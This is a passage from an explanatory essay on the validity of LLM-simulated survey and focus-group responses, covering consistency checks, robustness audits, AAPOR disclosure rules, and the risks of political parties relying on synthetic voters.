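Here n is the number of people in the pilot, c is the cost per person, N is the number of users who will receive the intervention, ℓ is the loss per user from a wrong decision, and κ is the largest error that would not matter. Suppose a label will reach a million users, a wrong decision costs $0.10 per user, and a pilot with 400 people costs $5 per person. If the pilot lowers the chance of a serious error from 30% to 10%, it costs $2,000 and saves an expected $20,000. Pilots are worth more when a wrong decision is expensive and when the intervention is unlike those in earlier experiments.

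### Cheaper checks and what they miss

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks that can reject a bad simulation before anyone pays for a large human study. It develops them on a content moderation task in which nine models rated how much harm claims could do to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person.

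One check is for logical consistency. If simulated men give a claim an average rating of 2 and simulated women give it a 4, the average person's rating should fall between them. Neumann and colleagues tested this on four divisive topics with 96 combinations of different models and prompt wordings. To pass, a combination had to put the average in the right range for at least 80% of claims, and only 12 did. They also tested whether one fixed mix of men and women could explain the average ratings across a whole topic, and 19 combinations passed.

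The other check is whether the simulation matches what experts expect, which is that men and women will agree about a statement such as "A circle is round" and differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. In the earliest version of GPT-3.5 tested, simulated men and women differed by 0.45 points on the obvious statements and 3.42 on abortion, while in GPT-4 they barely differed on either. Training the models on a small human sample, or putting human examples in the prompt, generally brought them closer to the experts' expectations but did not make them much more consistent.

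These checks are cheap and can keep a team from wasting money, but passing them is weak evidence of validity. The abortion check requires only a significant difference in the expected direction, so the 3.42-point gap on a six-point scale passes, although it looks more like a caricature. If the experts share a stereotype with the model, responses that reproduce it will also pass.

Ye and colleagues call for robustness audits, which test whether a result holds under small changes to the simulation's design. Their checklist, TRAILS, covers three levels of design, starting with the individual agent. In a simulated echo chamber, for example, polarisation shifted when they changed how strongly agents were linked to like-minded others and which agents had the most connections. An audit can show that a result depends on an arbitrary choice, but a stable result may still be wrong because, as Zerhoudi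 found, different models often share the same errors.

Anthis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that the main problems, such as too little diversity and poor generalisation to new situations, can be solved. They consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies, and think wider use may soon be possible as models improve. *This human study did not involve human subjects* also accepts exploratory use, but argues that even if simulations matched people in past studies, that can never guarantee a match in the next one, so a study meant to confirm an effect needs human data and a statistical correction.

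The evidence so far favours the stricter view for policy decisions. Only one of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed compared models with human forecasters on new scenarios. Newer models did not improve Peng and colleagues' digital twins overall, so they are not a reliable fix. However, the Baltimore survey supports the hopeful view for choosing questions, an exploratory use that both sides accept.

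### Professional rules and political uses

Professional guidance covers disclosure more than accuracy. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines research participants as human beings. Researchers who include AI-generated answers in a study of public opinion must identify them as such, and should not call data created by AI a "poll" or a "survey". They must also explain how they generated the answers, how many human responses they collected, and how they checked the AI's output. The code sets no minimum accuracy for simulations, so a study could follow these rules and still be badly wrong.

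For the AAPOR task force, Rothschild and colleagues rank simulated answers as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research. Among the uses of simulated answers, they consider pretesting the safest, filling in missing answers riskier, and replacing people altogether the riskiest. When researchers replace people, the task force recommends surveying at least some humans alongside the personas. It also advises repeating the checks over time, because companies can change their models without notice.

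The Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to the news report *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Verian, a research agency, advises against using simulated samples for public policy work because they can hide biases and miss the diversity of real views. Verian sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the comparisons with human data support its concerns.

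Political parties may be more tempted to use simulated personas, since they often need a quick reaction to a message. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers parties a decision matrix for AI-simulated focus groups, based on the purpose of the research, the risk of acting on it and how well human data support the simulation. Interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli rules out simulation for learning how voters make sense of politics, because much of a focus group's value lies in silences, embarrassment and body language. A party might use simulation to try out messages in an internal brainstorm, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance.

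The matrix sensibly ties the evidence to how serious a mistake would be, as the pilot formula does. Its third criterion is harder to apply. Novelli ranks personas that a chatbot invents as the weakest, populations that match real statistics in the middle, and digital twins as the most accurate. But in Peng and colleagues' studies, giving a twin far more personal detail did not make its answers more accurate on average. A party should therefore judge a simulation by how well it predicts held-out human answers to similar questions, whatever data went into building it.

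Better accuracy would not answer every objection. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University who studies political campaigns, told Karpas that leaders might take their idea of public opinion from AI and then repeat it to the public, which could come to accept it as real. For instance, politicians might announce that most voters want a false claim removed when no voter has been asked. Even if the simulated figure were right, those voters would have had no chance to say something the model did not predict.
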